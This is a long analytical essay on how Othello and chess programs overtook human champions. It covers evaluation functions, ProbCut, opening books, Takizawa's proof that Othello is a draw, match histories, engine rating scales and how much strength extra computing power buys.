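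We can roughly estimate the speed from ratings if we take The Moor's 280-point deficit in 1980 at face value. If Logistello led by just 75 points in 1997, the best programs had gained an average of 21 points a year on the champions. At that pace, going from 200 points behind to 200 ahead, the range in which each side's expected score is at least 24%, would take 19 years. If Logistello's lead was instead about 500 points, the average gain was 46 points a year and the same change would take just under nine years.

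The 17-year average probably hides uneven progress. Iago went from fifth place at Northwestern to a perfect score at Santa Cruz in seven months, after a change to its evaluation function. If Cerf's opinion was accurate, the best programs made up most of the 280 points in those seven months. Programs could therefore have overtaken the champions "within a few years", but nobody measured this. I lean towards thinking that the best programs were roughly level with the champions at some point in the 1980s, mainly because of the Rose game, and I would not be very surprised if the true date were 1981 or 1992.

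Althoefer was mistaken to call the Murakami match the first of its kind, since The Moor had played six games against Inoue in 1980. But no program seems to have played a match against a reigning champion in the 17 years between the two. Competitive Othello was a small world, and a program's author could usually find out whether it was better than the best humans only by paying for a match.

After 1997, players lost most of their interest in whether a human could beat the programs. Landau (2022), the American champion of 1984, writes that doing so has become almost impossible. A human who doesn't have a potentially winning position by the middle of the game has no chance, because the best programs play the second half perfectly.

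Analysing old games with a modern program could still narrow the range of dates. Records survive of the 77 games from Santa Cruz and of many championship games between humans, and the program could count how many discs each player gave away with each move. If Iago gave away fewer discs through its mistakes in 1981 than Cerf did through his, that would support Cerf's judgement better than the match results do.

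## How Othello programs improved

Iago in 1981 and Logistello in 1997 both used alpha-beta search, and in ordinary tournaments each had 30 minutes for all its moves. But they scored positions very differently, and Logistello had methods Iago lacked for skipping unpromising lines and learning openings. Logistello also ran on a far faster computer, so the gap between the two programs reflects both better hardware and better software.

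### What Iago counted instead of discs

According to *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, The Moor's 30-disc lead halfway through its 1981 game against Iago was worthless because Iago could still flip the discs back and The Moor had lost its mobility, meaning its freedom to choose among moves. Every move must flip an opposing disc, so a player who owns nearly all the discs has few left to flip. Iago kept limiting The Moor to a handful of legal moves, and left it only bad ones when it could.

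Another simple method gives each square a fixed value, high for corners and low for the squares beside them. Iago played this way at Northwestern. Brockington writes in *Keyano Unplugged*, a description of his own Othello program, that such a program will lose to one with a reasonable measure of mobility, however well its author tunes the values. A square's worth depends too much on the rest of the board. In the game against The Moor, the rewritten Iago moved three times to a square diagonally next to a corner. Each move gave up the corner, but Iago still won easily.

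Trying to own as few discs as possible doesn't work either. Rosenbloom shows a position where Black has 7 discs to White's 39 but just two legal moves, both of which let White take a corner.

Iago's new evaluation function combined four measures, each on a scale from −1000 to 1000. With m as the move number, the formula was

score = (312 + 6.24m) × edge stability + 36 × internal stability + c(m) × current mobility + 99 × potential mobility

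The weight c(m) rose from 52 at the first move to 135 at the last. A disc is stable if the opponent can never flip it. Corner discs are always stable, and they can make others of the same colour along the edge stable too. Potential mobility measured features likely to produce moves later, such as opposing discs next to empty squares.

Iago scored current mobility as 1000 × (p − o)/(p + o + 2), where p and o are the two sides' counts of available moves. An extra move matters most to a player who has almost none, so a lead of 4 to 1 scores 428, while a lead of 15 to 11 scores only 142 even though the difference is larger.

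Iago evaluated the edges using a table. An edge has eight squares, each black, white or empty, which makes 3^8 = 6,561 arrangements. Rosenbloom had the computer calculate a value for each in advance, starting from full edges and working backwards. Although edge stability had nearly five times the weight of current mobility at move 30, mobility still guided the middle of the game, because the edge values usually stayed small until one side could force its way to a corner.

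These measures had obvious gaps. At one point in its game against the program Aldaron, Iago had 11 legal moves, which its formula scored as excellent mobility, but seven of them lost a corner immediately. The edge table also valued each edge separately, so Iago could favour taking one corner even when that would lose the other three edges.

### Fitting the weights to games

Rosenbloom chose Iago's weights by starting from his own opinion of what mattered, then playing a few variations against each other. This method becomes impractical with many features, especially when they overlap. For example, a player with many moves now usually has good prospects for moves later, so adding scores for both can count the same advantage twice.

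Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan had BILL learn how to combine its features. They took positions from BILL's games against itself and sorted them by whether the side to move went on to win. They then calculated each feature's average value in won and lost positions, and how the features varied together. BILL scored a new position by how much more closely its combination of features resembled the won positions than the lost ones. Because the calculation included correlations, BILL no longer counted two features that usually rose together as separate advantages.

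BILL also measured mobility much faster. Counting legal moves took up most of Iago's evaluation time, at 3.4 milliseconds for each player compared with half a millisecond for everything else. BILL instead used precomputed tables of the discs that a player could flip along each row, column and diagonal. This method counts a move twice if it flips discs in two directions, but Brockington found the result only slightly less accurate than an exact count.

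Logistello applied the same idea to almost the whole evaluation. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) describes how it split the board into overlapping patterns, including long lines, edges and corner blocks. A 3-by-3 corner block has 3^9 = 19,683 possible arrangements, and a table stored a number for each. To score a position, Logistello looked up 46 such numbers, added them and adjusted the total slightly for which side was likely to move last. It used a different set of tables for each of 13 stages of the game.

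The tables held about 1.2 million weights, far too many to set by hand. Buro generated several million positions from games that Logistello played against itself and labelled each with its result under best play, or an estimate of it. He then used linear regression to choose the weights that minimized

E = Σ (rᵢ − eᵢ)²

where rᵢ is the labelled result of position i and eᵢ is the score that the tables give it. Buro no longer had to tell the program that mobility was valuable, because the line patterns captured it.

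An earlier version of Logistello had used the same patterns and training positions but estimated the value of each arrangement separately, ignoring correlations. Buro played it against the new version in 140-game tournaments. At equal search depth, the old version won between 26% and 35% of the time, which puts the new one roughly 110 to 180 Elo points ahead. When the new version searched seven to nine plies, the old one had to search two plies deeper to match it. Buro equates this gain with using a computer about ten times as fast.

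### Skipping lines that probably don't matter

Alpha-beta search skips a line only when it cannot change the choice of move. ProbCut, which Buro added to Logistello in 1994, also skips lines that are merely unlikely to change it. It relies on the fact that a shallow search usually gives a similar score to a deep one. Buro fitted the relationship to many positions:

deep score = a × shallow score + b + error

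The error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, also estimated from the data. Suppose a = 1, b = 0 and σ = 4 discs, and the program has already found a move worth 6 discs. It searches another move to four plies and gets a score of −4. An eight-ply search would have to score this move more than 10 discs higher for it to be the better one. An error that large, 2.5 standard deviations, happens less than 1% of the time, so the program skips the deep search and spends the time elsewhere.

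In Buro's tests, the best threshold for skipping a line was 1.5 standard deviations, which allows up to a 7% chance of error at each skip. Logistello with ProbCut still won 74% of 70 games against a version that searched every line to full depth.

Multi-ProbCut, a refinement from 1996, made such cuts at several depths and used stricter or looser limits at different stages of the game. With equal time, it searched 5 to 7 plies deeper along selected lines than a full search and won about 80% of games against it. The two were equally strong when Multi-ProbCut had only one twenty-fifth of the time. Brockington also found gains with his own version in Keyano, which then routinely searched four plies deeper along important lines and clearly beat versions of the program without Multi-ProbCut.

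### Opening books and exact endgames

Iago had no stored openings, but by the late 1990s Logistello had a book of about 23,000 games, most of which it had extended and checked without human help.

An opponent who beats a program that never changes its play can win again by repeating the same moves. Buro's method arranged past games in a tree and labelled the end of each line with its result. At every position, the program also searched for the best untried move and added it to the tree with an estimated score. It then worked backwards through the tree, as in an ordinary search. If a line lost, its score fell, and the program switched to the most promising alternative the next time. According to the web page *Logistello*, several computers worked on the book all day.

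Near the end of the game, programs could calculate exact results instead of estimating them. About 15 moves before the end, Iago could determine whether it could win, and about 13 moves before the end, it could find the move with the largest winning margin. Finding any winning move takes less work because the program can stop searching once it finds one. In a 30-minute game in 1997, Logistello could determine the winner with 22 to 26 squares empty and the exact score a move or two later.

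Solving the endgame exactly helped a program less against other programs than against humans. Brockington notes that the top programs usually solved the game within one or two moves of each other, so it mattered more to reach a winning position before then.

### How much came from faster computers

Rosenbloom wrote that computing power had not been the main determinant of success in computer Othello. The top two programs at the Northwestern tournament ran on microcomputers, as did the programs that came second to seventh at Santa Cruz. But the winner at Santa Cruz, Iago, ran on a large DECSystem 2060 instead of the older machine it had used at Northwestern, so its improvement in the seven months between the tournaments wasn't due only to software. Rosenbloom was also comparing programs from the same period, and good ideas could outweigh a faster computer in 1981 even if faster computers explain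 much of the progress over the next 16 years.

Logistello's development gives better evidence because Buro measured several changes separately. The next table shows each change, where possible, as the increase in computer speed that would have had the same effect.

| Change to Logistello | Measured effect | Equivalent speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Faster computer, 1993 to 1997 | 16,000 to 160,000 positions a second | 10 times |
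| Multi-ProbCut instead of full search | Equal strength in 1/25 of the time | 25 times |
| New evaluation function, 1997 | About two extra plies | 10 times |
| Better storage of searched positions, 1996 | 15–40% less search time | 1.2 to 1.7 times |
| Corrected error in the tables, 1996 | 57% wins against the old version | Not measured |

A 57% score corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.57/0.43) ≈ 49 Elo points. Correcting a single error therefore gained about as many points as the programs gained on champions in an average year from 1980 to 1997, according to the higher of the two estimates. But if Buro used 140 games, as in his other tests, the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 110 points.

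The software gains in the second and third rows together equal a speed-up of about 250 times, or eight doublings. The faster computer added a tenfold speed-up, or 3.3 doublings. On this count, software produced about 70% of Logistello's improvement in those four years. The split is rough because the gains may overlap. ProbCut works better with an accurate evaluation function, and some of the tenfold speed-up may have come from more efficient code.

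Hardware looks more important over the whole period from Iago to Logistello. Iago took about 4 milliseconds to evaluate a position, so it could evaluate roughly 250 a second. Logistello's speed of 160,000 positions a second was about 640 times as high, or 9.3 doublings in 16 years. That speedup would add 4 to 6 plies to Iago's search, depending on how well the program orders its moves, and raise its average depth from 6.3 plies to between 10 and 12. Logistello searched every line to 10 to 15 plies, so speed explains most of the increase. ProbCut let it follow selected lines to 18 to 23 plies.

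Even this understates what faster computers contributed, because it counts only the computing power used in play. Buro's better software also depended on computing power used in training. Generating millions of training positions and fitting over a million weights would hardly have been practical on Rosenbloom's machine.

Later programs show how much software improvements alone might have achieved. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) describes a widespread view among accomplished players that *Edax*, a strong open-source program, can match or surpass the best humans by looking only 10 plies ahead. Logistello's PC could already search that deep in 1997. However, Edax searches further as the endgame approaches, and the players' view is an opinion, not a match result. Modern evaluation functions are also much larger than Logistello's. *Compressing the Evaluation Function With Small-Scale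 Deep Learning on Othello* (Yamana and Hoshino, 2026) puts the usual size of an accurate one at 10 to 40 million parameters.

### Why Othello suits computers

Human Othello players struggle to keep track of the discs several moves ahead because a single move can flip many of them. A chess move changes only a few squares, so a player can keep most of the board in mind unchanged. An Othello program updates the board without error however many discs flip.

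An Othello player can also never have more legal moves than there are empty squares, so the tree of possible continuations narrows towards the end of the game, when a small mistake can decide the result. Logistello could solve positions with four or five times as many empty squares as the one in which David Shaman missed his only winning move.

In Othello, small tables can capture much of what makes a position good, because lines determine which discs a player can flip, and corners and edges determine which discs are safe. Buro wrote in 2000 that competing with the human champion at chess took hardware equivalent to about 2,000 ordinary PCs, while one PC was enough for Othello. In Go, where nobody had found a good evaluation function, amateurs still beat the best programs easily.

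In Othello, making the last move in a closed-off region of the board is a large advantage because the opponent cannot flip those discs back. Early in the game, that last move is too far ahead for a program to find by searching. Brockington says that the evaluation function has to supply this knowledge, and strong human players were already using it.

### How Takizawa solved the game

Takizawa's 2023 proof that Othello is a draw did not need to examine all 10^28 or so positions. To show that a player can secure a draw, a program only has to find one good reply to each move the opponent might make. Doing this for both players proves that neither can force a win.

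Takizawa first listed every position that can arise after ten moves, when 50 squares are empty. There were about 3 million, counting mirror images and rotations as one and leaving out those with no legal move. He had Edax evaluate each for ten seconds, and the close ones for longer. He then selected 2,587 positions whose predicted results, if all correct, would prove that the game is a draw.

To check each prediction, he extended the search to positions with 36 empty squares, which Edax could solve exactly. When an exact result differed from its estimate, he added it to the records and ran the selection again, which could produce new positions to solve. The process ended when no unproved position remained. Yamana (2024), in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, an article in the magazine of Japan's computing society, points out that this resembles APHID, an older method for searching on many processors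 that Brockington used in Keyano in the 1990s.

Takizawa's positions with 36 empty squares were separate problems, so a cluster of computers could solve many at once. Dividing the problem this way avoided the common difficulty that processors sharing one search may examine lines a single processor would have skipped (Yamana, 2023, *Parallel Game Tree Search for Complete Analysis of 8x8 Othello*).

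In total, Edax searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions. Takizawa reports a speed of 12 million positions a second per gigahertz on each processor core, so a single 3 GHz core would take about 1,300 years to do this. Ten thousand such cores could finish in seven weeks. At the 480,000 positions a second that Logistello reached in endgames on its 1997 PC, the same search would have taken 100,000 years.

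Much of the effort went into positions where one side was far ahead. A player would assume that the leading side wins, but the proof required verifying it. Edax also evaluated some of these positions badly, perhaps because they seldom occur in real games, and those positions took a long time to solve.

The main technical criticism concerned a change Takizawa had made to Edax. In *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), a thread on a computer chess forum, John Kominek asked whether Edax might still have been skipping lines based on estimates, as ProbCut does, which would have invalidated the proof. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, replied that the program turns off such cuts when it solves a position exactly. He then read the modified code and approved it. The change affected only the preliminary, shallower searches, and it made almost no difference to the running time on 37 test positions.

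Hardware faults could also have caused errors. Takizawa says he cannot rule this out entirely, but most of the calculations ran on computers with memory that detects and corrects errors. He also published the code and results, so others can recalculate any doubtful position.

### What a ceiling does to further gains

As a program approaches perfect play, fixing its remaining mistakes adds fewer and fewer rating points. Against a perfect opponent, a program can never win, so it either draws or makes a mistake that loses. The table converts the share of games it loses into a rating deficit.

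| Games lost to a perfect opponent | Expected score | Elo points behind |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.10 | 382 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 147 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 70 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 35 |
| 5% | 0.475 | 17 |

Halving losses from 80% to 40% raises the rating by 235 points, while halving them from 10% to 5% raises it by only 18. Each doubling of computing power could therefore remove the same proportion of mistakes and still add less to the rating than the one before.

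This ceiling probably did little to slow programs as they overtook humans. Champions still made frequent mistakes in the last twelve moves, so a program could surpass them while playing far from perfectly. Logistello already played its endgames perfectly in 1997, so any improvement had to come earlier in the game.

Modern programs seem much closer to perfect play. Takizawa's predictions for 2,587 positions were all correct, though some of the positions may have been easy to judge. Yamana says players considered a draw almost certain even before the proof. He expects the result to change human play very little, since nobody could memorize all the best moves.

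Even a program that always draws with a perfect opponent can improve its results against weaker ones by exploiting their mistakes better. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, describes a stricter kind of solution that finds the best reply to every mistake by the opponent, as long as the program has followed the solution from the start. So far he has produced one for 6-by-6 Othello. It required searching 43 billion positions, 32 times as many as were needed for a solution that guarantees only the result under perfect play.

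## Chess ratings and matches since 1957

Chess has a much fuller record than Othello, where programs and champions met too rarely to show when programs moved ahead, which could have been at almost any time from 1981 to the early 1990s. Chess programs have entered rated human tournaments since the 1960s, and world champions played matches against them until 2006. Programs took about half a century to go from beginner to champion level. In roughly the last ten of those years, the best humans went from beating the top programs to hardly ever winning a game against them.

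### Forty-nine years from beginner to champion

AI Impacts, a research project that studies the pace of AI progress, has estimated how long programs took to cross the human range. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), that range runs from about 800 for a beginner to Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Programs entered it by 1957, when the Bernstein program, probably the first to play complete games, had a rating of around 800. They left it in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list for chess computers. The human record at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2851. The average gain over those 49 years was

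(2902 − 800)/49 ≈ 43 Elo points a year

The figure for 1957 is poorly sourced. AI Impacts took it from a diagram in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems to give no source for it. Another unsourced diagram, from 2002, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. That can hardly be right, since Alan Turing published the first program able to play a full game in 1951, and people had to work out its moves by hand.

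The average yearly gain depends little on the starting point. It was 37 points if the true 1957 rating was 300 points higher, and 49 points if it was 300 points lower. The ratings from 1968 to 1989 in the next table also come from real tournaments.

| Year | Program | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein program | About 800 | Unsourced diagram |
| 1968 | Mac Hack VI | 1529 | US tournaments |
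| 1978 | Chess 4.6 | 2040 | US tournaments |
| 1981 | Cray Blitz | 2258 | US tournaments |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | 2500 | US tournaments |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | Swedish computer list |

Mac Hack was about as good as the average American tournament player. From its rating in 1968 to Rybka's in 2006, programs gained an average of 36 points a year. The average rises to 39 if US ratings ran 100 points above international ones, as people usually assume.

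Progress was also fairly regular. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the Swedish ratings between 1984 and 2018 and found only one notable jump, which put programs four years ahead of trend in 2008. The top rating rose by 303 points that year, partly because the testers had switched to a much faster PC.

The Swedish list covers programs that people could run at home, so its ratings lagged behind those of the best machines. At the end of 1989, its top program was rated 2027. Deep Thought, which used special-purpose chips, had just won a prize for reaching 2500 on the American scale. The Swedish testers put American ratings about 150 points above their own, so Deep Thought was still more than 300 points ahead. Special-purpose machines therefore caught up with the champion several years before home computers did.

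Experts still disagreed widely about when a program would beat every human player. Some of their forecasts are recorded in a book with a preface by Ken Thompson (1990), who helped build the chess machine Belle. In 1958 the prediction was that it would take ten years. At a panel discussion in 1984, one expert said five years, two said about the end of the century, and Thompson said "eventually, it is inevitable". Tony Marsland answered "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known".

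Extending the rating trend would have given a decent forecast. The chess computer Belle performed at 2363 in the 1983 US Open, or about 2260 on the international scale, an average gain of 56 points a year since 1957. Kasparov's rating in 1985 was 2715. At 56 points a year, a program would have caught him in about 1991, six years before one beat him in a match. The forecast would have been too early partly because Kasparov gained another 80 points by 1997.

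### The matches against champions

In 1968 David Levy, an international master (one title below grandmaster), bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, then the strongest program, 3½–1½. In April 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, the computer world champion, 4–0, but in December 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought.

Levy was rated 2320 in 1978, far below champion level. Kasparov won both his games against Deep Thought two months before Levy lost all four of his. The table shows how the top players did over the next 17 years.

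| Year | Human | Program | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Kasparov | Deep Thought | 0 out of 2 |
| 1996 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2 out of 6 |
| 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 3½ out of 6 |
| 2002 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4 out of 8 |
| January 2003 | Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3 out of 6 |
| November 2003 | Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2 out of 4 |
| 2005 | Adams | Hydra | 5½ out of 6 |
| 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4 out of 6 |

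IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of its 1996 match against Garry Kasparov, the first time a reigning world champion had lost a game to a computer at normal tournament speed. Kasparov then won three games and drew two. For the rematch in May 1997, IBM gave the machine faster processors and a better evaluation function. According to the Internet Chess Club (2025), it could analyse more than 200 million positions a second. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last badly.

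The three matches after 1997, which people remember as the year computers took over chess, were all drawn. Kasparov and his successor Vladimir Kramnik played them against programs that ran on computers anyone could buy. Each side won four of the 18 games, and the other ten were drawn. This sample is too small to show that the two sides were exactly equal, but it makes a lead of more than about 110 rating points for either side unlikely.

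The decisive defeats came soon afterwards. Teams of three grandmasters lost to three programs by 8½–3½ in 2004 and 8–4 in 2005. Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, drew one game and lost five against Hydra, a machine with 64 processors. On 21 November 2005 Ruslan Ponomariov beat the program Fritz, the last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions. A year later Kramnik drew four games against Deep Fritz and lost two, one of them by overlooking a checkmate on the next move.

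Programs overtook ordinary grandmasters more gradually. At the Harvard Cup, an annual contest between grandmasters and programs, the programs scored 16% in 1989, 28% in 1992 and 35% in 1995. They scored 69% in the two team matches of 2004 and 2005. These percentages correspond to playing about 290 rating points below their opponents in 1989 and about 140 points above them by 2005, a gain of 27 points a year. The programs probably improved faster than that, because the later human teams included several former world champions.

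### Why winning a match does not prove a higher rating

AI Impacts points out that Deep Blue's victory doesn't imply that it would have had a higher rating than Kasparov. The match was too short to show this. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of scoring at least 3½ out of 6. Even a program 100 points weaker would do so in about one match in ten.

Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that Kasparov was rated 2795 when he lost to Deep Blue. The 3½–2½ score suggests a lead of 58 points, which would put Deep Blue at about 2850. But with so few games, a machine anywhere from 150 points weaker than Kasparov to 300 points stronger could plausibly have produced that result. IBM dismantled Deep Blue after the match, so it never played enough games to earn a proper rating.

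The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which published the Swedish list, learned this lesson with much larger samples. It said in 1995 that it had once considered 40 games between two computers a lot, but had since found that so few games can almost never show for certain which computer is better. It first rated one machine, Mephisto Polgar, at 2057 after 94 games, but that rating had fallen to 1973 after 1,693 games.

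The match conditions also mattered. In 1997 Kasparov could not study Deep Blue's recent games, while IBM's team could study hundreds of his and change the program between games. In 2002 Kramnik had a copy of Deep Fritz to practise with for several months, and its programmers could not change it afterwards. If a game lasted more than 56 moves, he could stop for the night and analyse the position with his copy. He still only drew the match, although he lost half a point by resigning a game he could probably have drawn.

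Results also depended on how much time the players had. In 1998, Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, played the program Rebel 10 at three speeds. Rebel won 3–1 in games with five minutes a side plus a few seconds per move, and 1½–½ with fifteen minutes a side. Anand won the two games at normal tournament speed 1½–½. These samples are tiny, but other results also suggest that programs caught up first in fast games. The program Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a rapid tournament in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him in a match.

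If this pattern continues at slower speeds, programs may have overtaken humans even later in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. Even with ideal pruning, a chess program given ten times as much thinking time can look only about 1.3 plies further ahead. A human can spend the extra time on the few lines that matter, and can catch many of the oversights that lose fast games. Extra time would then have helped humans more than it helped the programs of the 1990s, which also had to run on PCs with very little memory.

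This argument is plausible, but two slow games against Anand are weak evidence for it. The argument also doesn't conflict with Kling's experience. Parsons's program improved when it had an hour per move, but Kling didn't get that long to reply. A program with unlimited time could beat a hurried human years before it could beat one who had as much time.

### How steady progress reverses results quickly

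A program that gains rating points at a constant rate will still overtake the champion in what looks like a rush. Suppose the program gains g points a year on the champion and draws level in year t₀. Its lead in year t is then g(t − t₀), and the Elo formula gives its expected score as

E(t) = 1/(1 + 10^(−g(t − t₀)/400))

The next table uses the average gain of 43 points a year and assumes that the champion's rating stays constant.

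| Years from equality | Rating difference | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 before | −860 | 0.7% |
| 15 before | −645 | 2% |
| 10 before | −430 | 8% |
| 5 before | −215 | 22% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 after | +215 | 78% |
| 10 after | +430 | 92% |
| 15 after | +645 | 98% |

The program adds the same 215 rating points in every row. Its expected score rises by less than two percentage points in the first five years shown and by 28 in the five years before its rating equals the champion's. Around that point the score rises by six percentage points a year, compared with less than 0.2 a year two decades earlier. Anyone who follows only the games against the champion will therefore see almost no change in the results for a long time.

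Solving the formula for time gives the length of the crossing period. For the program's expected score to rise from 1 − s to s takes

T = (800/g) × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)) years

With s = 0.76 and g = 43, the program takes about 9.3 years to go from 200 points below the champion to 200 above. Gaining another 200 points takes just under five years and raises its expected score to 91%. The human range is more than 2,000 points wide, so the 400 points around the champion make up less than a fifth of it.

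Other estimates of the pace don't change the result much. At 36 points a year, the rate from Mac Hack to Rybka, the same 400 points take 11 years. The leaders of the Swedish list gained about 58 points a year between 1984 and 2006, and at that rate it would take seven years.

The match results fit this picture reasonably well. If programs on commercial computers drew level in 2003, the formula predicts a score of 68% three years later, and Deep Fritz scored 67% against Kramnik. Such close agreement in a six-game match is partly luck. The formula predicts only 15% for 1996, when Deep Blue scored 33%, but Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine well ahead of anything on sale.

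Kling attributed his sudden defeat to the repeated doubling of computer speed. That doubling may be why ratings kept rising, but the rise didn't have to accelerate for the defeat to seem sudden. A steady gain of 43 points a year would take a program from usually losing to usually winning within about a decade.

In practice, the champion's rating does not stay constant. The human record rose from 2851 to 2882 after 2006, and the scale may also have shifted. According to a rating-reform proposal published by FIDE, ratings have been deflating, and this has almost certainly reached the top 1,000 players. If so, a given rating now represents better play than it used to. Changes of this size are small beside 43 points a year and would lengthen the crossing period only slightly.

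### What engine ratings measure now

Chess programs, usually called engines, have kept improving since 2006. The top engine on the Swedish list was rated 3586 when the list ended in 2023. Chessdom's *New record* reports a rating of 3707 for the engine Stockfish on the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) list. In December 2026, Pohl (2026), who runs one of the larger independent tests, rated the latest release, Stockfish 19, at 3905.

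These numbers do not form a single series. Pohl chose 3905 as a fixed reference point and calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines no longer have a realistic human rating. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for chess variants that shuffle the starting position. The two ratings differ by 264 points because each list has its own opponents and zero point.

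Because the zero point is arbitrary, only games against humans can connect engine ratings to human ones. SSDF used several hundred such games from serious tournaments and repeatedly found that its ratings were too high. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* lists six reductions between 1985 and 1989, totalling about 180 points, and one of 100 points in 2000. By 1995 SSDF was finding it hard to arrange meaningful games against humans because the programs had become too good.

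Rybka's 2006 rating of 2902 therefore depends on a long chain of games between programs. The top program would have passed Kasparov's record in 2002 if the scale was 100 points too low, or in 2008 if it was 100 points too high. The time from 1957 to that point could thus be 45 or 51 years instead of 49, which hardly affects the average gain.

The scale may have been stretched as well as shifted. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that games between programs exaggerate the differences between them, because programs have much the same strengths. A program that searches slightly further ahead than a similar one will beat it regularly, but may gain much less against a human who plays differently. On this view, the ratings were too high for the best programs and too low for the worst. Programs would have gained fewer than 43 points a year on the human scale, and the crossing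 period would have been longer than nine years.

Among the strongest programs, draws cause the opposite problem by making differences in strength look small. In a 100-game TCEC final in 2019, Stockfish won 14 games, lost 5 and drew 81, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. That result corresponds to a lead of 31 Elo points. If Stockfish had won all 19 decisive games, its lead would still have been only 67 points.

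Organisers now choose the openings to reduce draws. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) records that the engines had almost no freedom to choose their openings and played each one twice, swapping colours. Many of these openings favour one colour. In Pohl's 39,000 test games, which use unbalanced openings, White won 36.5% and Black won 41 games in total. In the 2026 TCEC final, Stockfish won 41 games against Reckless, lost 23 and drew 36, a lead of 63 Elo points.

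By the usual calculation, Stockfish therefore won more convincingly in 2026 than in 2019. Some engine testers prefer to ignore draws, and Schröder's *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* does this for one rating list. Ignoring draws in the two matches reverses the order, giving Stockfish a lead of 179 points in 2019 and 100 in 2026. Neither method is clearly right. An unbalanced opening often gives each engine one win, and the win by the engine that loses the match is then little evidence of its strength.

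Measurements of a single upgrade vary just as much. The developers of Stockfish reported that version 18 was up to 46 points stronger than version 17 and won four times as many pairs of games as it lost. In Pohl's ratings, the gap between the two versions was 29 points. In an amateur test by SCCT (2026), where 73% of the leaders' games were draws, it was 3 points, less than the margin of error. The developers also report a gain of up to 44 points for Stockfish 19, so engines are still improving, but rating points gained today aren't equivalent to those gained in 1985.

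Handicap games can still compare engines with humans, because the handicap brings the expected score close enough to even to be informative. In 2020 the engine Komodo played without a knight against David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster, and lost 5–1. Later that year it gave Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, a two-pawn advantage in eight games of fifteen minutes. Nakamura drew three and lost five.

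## How much playing strength more computing power buys

Chess programs have gained rating points for more than sixty years, while both computers and software improved. The ratings alone therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from faster hardware. Experiments that change either the hardware or the software and hold the other fixed can separate the two effects, but their results differ surprisingly.

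### Sixty years of chess and Go programs

Thompson and colleagues compared the ratings of 31 chess programs with the computing power each used in play, measured in positions examined per second. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or 73 per doubling. Among 104 Go programs since 1990, the gain was 246 points per tenfold increase. When planning its hardware, the Deep Blue team had expected a tenfold increase in speed to add 200 points.

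The relationship has the form

R = a + 242 × log₁₀(C)

where R is the rating, C the computing power and a a constant. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 positions a second therefore adds as many points as going from 100 million to a billion, although the second step takes 100,000 times as much extra computing. In chess, computing power grew by 38% a year, or a factor of 10^0.14, which implies 0.14 × 242 ≈ 34 points a year. The actual average was 37.6.

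### Why 88% is not hardware's share of the gain

Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go. These percentages, known as R², only measure how closely the programs lie to the fitted line. The chess figure therefore doesn't mean that hardware caused 88% of the progress and software the other 12%.

Suppose computing power grows by a factor of 10^0.14 a year and each tenfold increase adds 120 rating points, so that hardware adds 17 points a year. Suppose better software adds another 21, for a total of 38 points a year. If both ratings and computing power follow perfectly smooth trends, a regression of ratings on the logarithm of computing power gives 270 points per tenfold increase and an R² of 100%, although hardware caused less than half of the gain.

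In the real chess data, the calendar year alone explains 88% of the variation in the programs' computing power (on a logarithmic scale), so anything else that improved steadily over those decades would also have fitted the ratings well. The lower figure for Go doesn't show that hardware mattered less there. Go programs' ratings typically lie about 400 points from their fitted line, compared with 180 in chess, and inaccurate ratings would cause this wider scatter even if hardware had caused all the progress.

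Thompson and colleagues base their case for causation on experiments in each field that show computing power improving results, and on the large sums people paid for bigger machines, rather than on the regression. Both are good evidence that hardware helps, but neither shows how much of the total improvement came from hardware. Their conclusion is also more careful than the percentages suggest, because it credits computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Counting positions per second makes the contributions of hardware and software even harder to separate, since a programmer can raise that number by writing faster code.

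### Matches between a program and a deeper copy of itself

Ken Thompson, who co-built Belle (and is not the Neil Thompson of the regressions), ran a cleaner test. He had Belle play against itself with one side searching one ply deeper and everything else the same, so only the extra search could explain the results.

*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results of experiments on how much strength chess programs gain from more computing power. Belle gained an average of 246 Elo points per ply at depths from 3 to 8 in 1982, and 217 at depths from 4 to 9 in 1983. With ideal pruning, searching one ply deeper takes 5.9 times as much work, so these gains equal 96 and 85 points per doubling of computing power. In tests that varied the number of processors, the parallel program Zugzwang gained 109 points per doubling, with no sign of a decline over nine doublings.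 In Carlini's test of Crafty on a 1996 PC, ten times as much time added 384 points, or 116 per doubling.

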